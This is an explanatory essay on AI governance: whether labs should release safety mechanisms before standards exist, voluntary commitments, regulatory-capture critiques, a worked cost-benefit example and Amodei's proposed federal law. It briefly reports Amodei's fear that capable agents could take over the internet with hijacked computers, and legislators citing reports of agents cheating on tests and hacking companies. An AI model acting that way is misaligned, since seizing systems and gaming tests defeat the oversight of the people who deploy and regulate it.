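The harm that a safeguard would prevent continues while committees negotiate a standard. Europe's first standard for the AI Act took more than three years. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a group of agents like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. This is one executive's fear, and he has a commercial interest in how people see AI. But if he is even roughly right, a standard that takes three years will arrive too late.

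Governments have moved slowly too. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. In September, PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Meanwhile, Anthropic said in the autumn that it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

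Releasing a mechanism also produces evidence that a committee cannot get by discussing a draft. Similarly, Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the problems that matter now. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. A committee that writes a test for a filter nobody has built has the same problem. However, a lab can gather much of this evidence in a limited trial.

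A working example can become the model for a law, as the labs' safety frameworks did. A more recent example spread faster. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who check whether a lab keeps its safety promises. On 29 September, the leading labs signed an accord at the White House that, by Amodei's account, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige labs to take those steps.

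### The case for waiting

A company that moves first also makes choices for everyone who follows. Later participants can revise those choices, as they did when they added a login scheme to MCP, but they start from the first company's design.

Adopters also lose the work they have done when the first design does not last, as happened to companies that built on Google's Attribution Reporting. These losses hurt small firms most, because they cannot easily spare engineers to follow a larger company's changes of plan.

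A lab that defines safety for itself may choose a definition that suits its business. One with strong filters and weak security can publish its filter results and say little about theft. The lab may believe its definition is right, which makes the bias harder to notice. Agreement with rivals only partly fixes this, because companies in the same industry share some interests, such as low costs.

### Voluntary safety measures as a way to steer regulation

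*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) develops this suspicion furthest. It builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 argument that programmers can write code to reduce the burden the law places on them, as the makers of file-sharing networks did with copyright law. The paper applies this argument to technologies that companies present as protective, and describes two ways these technologies can weaken regulation.

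A company practices avoidance when it uses a technology to argue that a law doesn't apply to it. In 2018 Google and Mastercard used encryption to match online advertisements with purchases in shops, a task much like the one Google later gave to Attribution Reporting. They could share the results while saying that neither saw personal information identifying the other's customers. In 2021 Google told the European Commission that giving priority to privacy-enhancing technologies would make it hard to comply with some of the AI Act's proposed rules on datasets.

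The other is change, in which a company uses a safety measure to influence what the law will be. Yew and Judge's main example is the testing of AI models for dangerous capabilities. Labs present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises such as "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard". But labs have also described the science of testing as too immature for strict laws. Writing about a proposed California bill in 2024, Amodei called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, while binding rules remain premature.

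Yew and Judge add that labs help fund some of the outside research on testing, and that Britain's AI institute often keeps its results private. They compare the arrangement to that of credit rating agencies, which had a reason to give good ratings because the banks that issued the bonds paid them.

Critics do not claim that the measures fail to protect anyone. A measure can serve a company's interests and still reduce harm, so the best reply is to ask whether it has replaced a law or led to one. Several laws now include the labs' frameworks. Amodei also wants more regulation than he did in 2024, including compulsory testing, freedom for states to go further and no protection from liability for companies that comply. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for that.

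This rebuts the claim that voluntary measures keep binding law away, at least in these cases. It is weaker evidence against the claim that they shape the law to suit the labs. California adopted the labs' kind of document and let them decide how strict it should be, which is close to what Yew and Judge would predict. A company also risks little by supporting a tough law while Congress shows no sign of passing one.

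The Privacy Sandbox only partly fits their account. Google presented its features as protective, and they would have let targeted advertising continue, but that advertising would have remained subject to European privacy law, since companies still needed consent to use nearly all of the features.

### A worked example

A simple rule shows why the answer depends on the mechanism. All the numbers here are invented, and the units are arbitrary. Releasing first is better when:

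monthly benefit × months of waiting > chance of a later mismatch × cost of migration and lost trust

A mismatch occurs when the eventual standard differs from what the lab released, so everyone who adopted the early version has to change. Suppose agreement would take 18 months, the chance of a mismatch is 60%, and a mismatch would cause a loss of 30.

| Benefit per month | Gained by releasing now | Expected cost of a mismatch | Better choice |
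|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 18 = 36 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | Release |
| 0.2 | 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | Wait |

Releasing now and waiting are equally good at a benefit of 1 a month. With a benefit of 2 a month, the lab should release even if a mismatch is certain, because the total benefit of 36 is more than the loss of 30 from a mismatch. With a benefit of 0.2 a month, it should release only if the chance of a mismatch is below 12%.

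The same mechanism can move from one row to the other depending on how many platforms use it. Suppose a watermark is worth 2 a month if every large platform checks for it. If only a tenth of them do and the benefit shrinks in proportion, it is worth 0.2. Protected Audience was an extreme case, because it protected almost nobody while AdCo could keep using cookies.

The formula leaves out several things that could reverse the result:

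- **Whether the mechanism works.** A filter that gives false confidence may have a negative benefit, especially if the lab releases a more dangerous model because of it.
- **Whether agreement ever comes.** The rule assumes that a standard arrives after 18 months and that waiting avoids the mismatch entirely. Negotiations can last longer, fail or produce something worse.
- **Who gains and who pays.** The lab may gain the reputation while other companies pay to migrate, and the lab is usually the one choosing the numbers.
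- **Disasters.** An average can hide a small chance of a harm that nobody could repair.
- **What the release changes.** Experience may improve the standard, as it did with SPDY, or so many companies may adopt a poor design that it becomes expensive to replace.

It also leaves out options between full release and waiting, such as a limited trial. Suppose a trial delivered half of the smaller benefit, or 0.1 a month. With few companies relying on it, the loss from a mismatch might be only 2 instead of 30. Over 18 months, the trial would gain 1.8 against an expected loss of 1.2, so it would be worth running even though a full release would not.

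### Middle courses

Browser makers and AI companies already use several arrangements that fall between a full release and waiting.

| Course | Who uses or proposes it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A limited trial with an end date | Chromium, in its origin trials | A small trial can miss problems that appear only in wide use |
| Published objections | Apple and Mozilla, in their standards positions | The developer can ignore them, and AI labs have no such register |
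| Outside evaluation before release | Beugin and colleagues for browser features, and several proposals for AI models | The evaluator needs access, staff and some power over the result |
| A removal plan | Chromium, in its process for retiring features | Removing a mechanism does not undo the harm it has done |
| Transfer to a shared body | Google with SPDY, and Anthropic with MCP | The transfer often comes after the design has spread |

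Anthropic's recent measures resemble trials. Michael Parekh, who writes an AI newsletter, reports that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). The measures include a 14-day wait before using a new model to build the next one. If Anthropic gave the wait an end date, as Chromium does with its trials, and published its benefits and drawbacks, other labs could judge it on its results rather than on an announcement.

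A lab can be required to submit to outside evaluation without the evaluator being able to hold up a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses a proposal under which CAISI, the US government's testing body, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. It thinks government assessors might work faster than a new private industry, since there are roughly five frontier labs to cover.

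The Topics review shows a benefit and a drawback of that design. A deadline would have hurried the W3C's architecture group, which was slow to answer Google's technical question. But a developer that knows it can ship anyway, as Google did, has less reason to resolve the reviewers' objections.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that bank supervisors matter because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator who works inside a lab by invitation can report a problem but has to rely on the lab or public pressure to get it fixed.

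### Pacing the Frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that appeared on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies proposed that governments prepare ways to reach agreement before anyone needed them. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures when it appeared. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the effort (The Standard, *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*).

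Frontier lab employees who signed an open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that once AI automated AI research, capabilities might advance faster than people could understand or control them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* notes that they wanted mechanisms for future coordination and did not ask anyone to slow down yet. One signatory added that the effort had to be international and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". Their request does not require any lab to delay its own safeguards while governments work out how to verify a slowdown.

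In September Amodei sorted his proposals by how much agreement they needed. Anthropic could accept embedded evaluators by itself. Common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress required agreement from other companies, and sometimes government support because of legal obstacles. Coordination with authoritarian states required governments. This is a sensible way for a lab to divide its plans, because it can start on what it can do alone while it argues for the rest.

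### Amodei's proposed law and its critics

On 30 November Amodei outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier of AI. Parekh lists its five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks every time they started training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
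3. Evaluators would work inside the labs.
4. Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The power to block a model partly resolves Karpf's objection, because evaluators could report to someone with legal authority. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Labs would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Two leading rivals therefore favour binding limits in principle but have not agreed on which ones.

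David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to control. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of assessments and audits, especially when they sell a single family of models, but companies that make many small custom models cannot. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that anyone can download and alter.

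The charge makes economic sense, because a compliance cost that is trivial for Anthropic could ruin a startup. How far it applies depends on which companies the law covers, and Amodei limits his proposal to those at or near the frontier. Sacks had warned in October that a bill he said Anthropic had written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the bill would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as a frontier model. Sacks has a point, because more companies will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could address this by raising the threshold over time or by defining the frontier relative to the most capable models.

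Sacks would rather have the labs act alone. In September he told them to go ahead and slow down, since "you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, likewise said that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Sacks wants to discipline the labs through product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, rather than through a system of approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

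Liability gives a lab a reason to be careful before any committee acts, and it costs a harmless startup little. But courts act after the damage is done, and a company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that liability is necessary but not sufficient. It also doesn't remove the competitive pressure that the employees described, because a lab that slows down loses customers immediately, while a careless rival may not face a lawsuit for years, if ever.

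Some critics who want regulation share Sacks's distrust of the labs. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), the journalist Timothy Noah calls Trump foolish for opposing regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. State legislators have already written some rules. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (September 2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a warning shot. VandeHei and Allen found no new federal laws 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.
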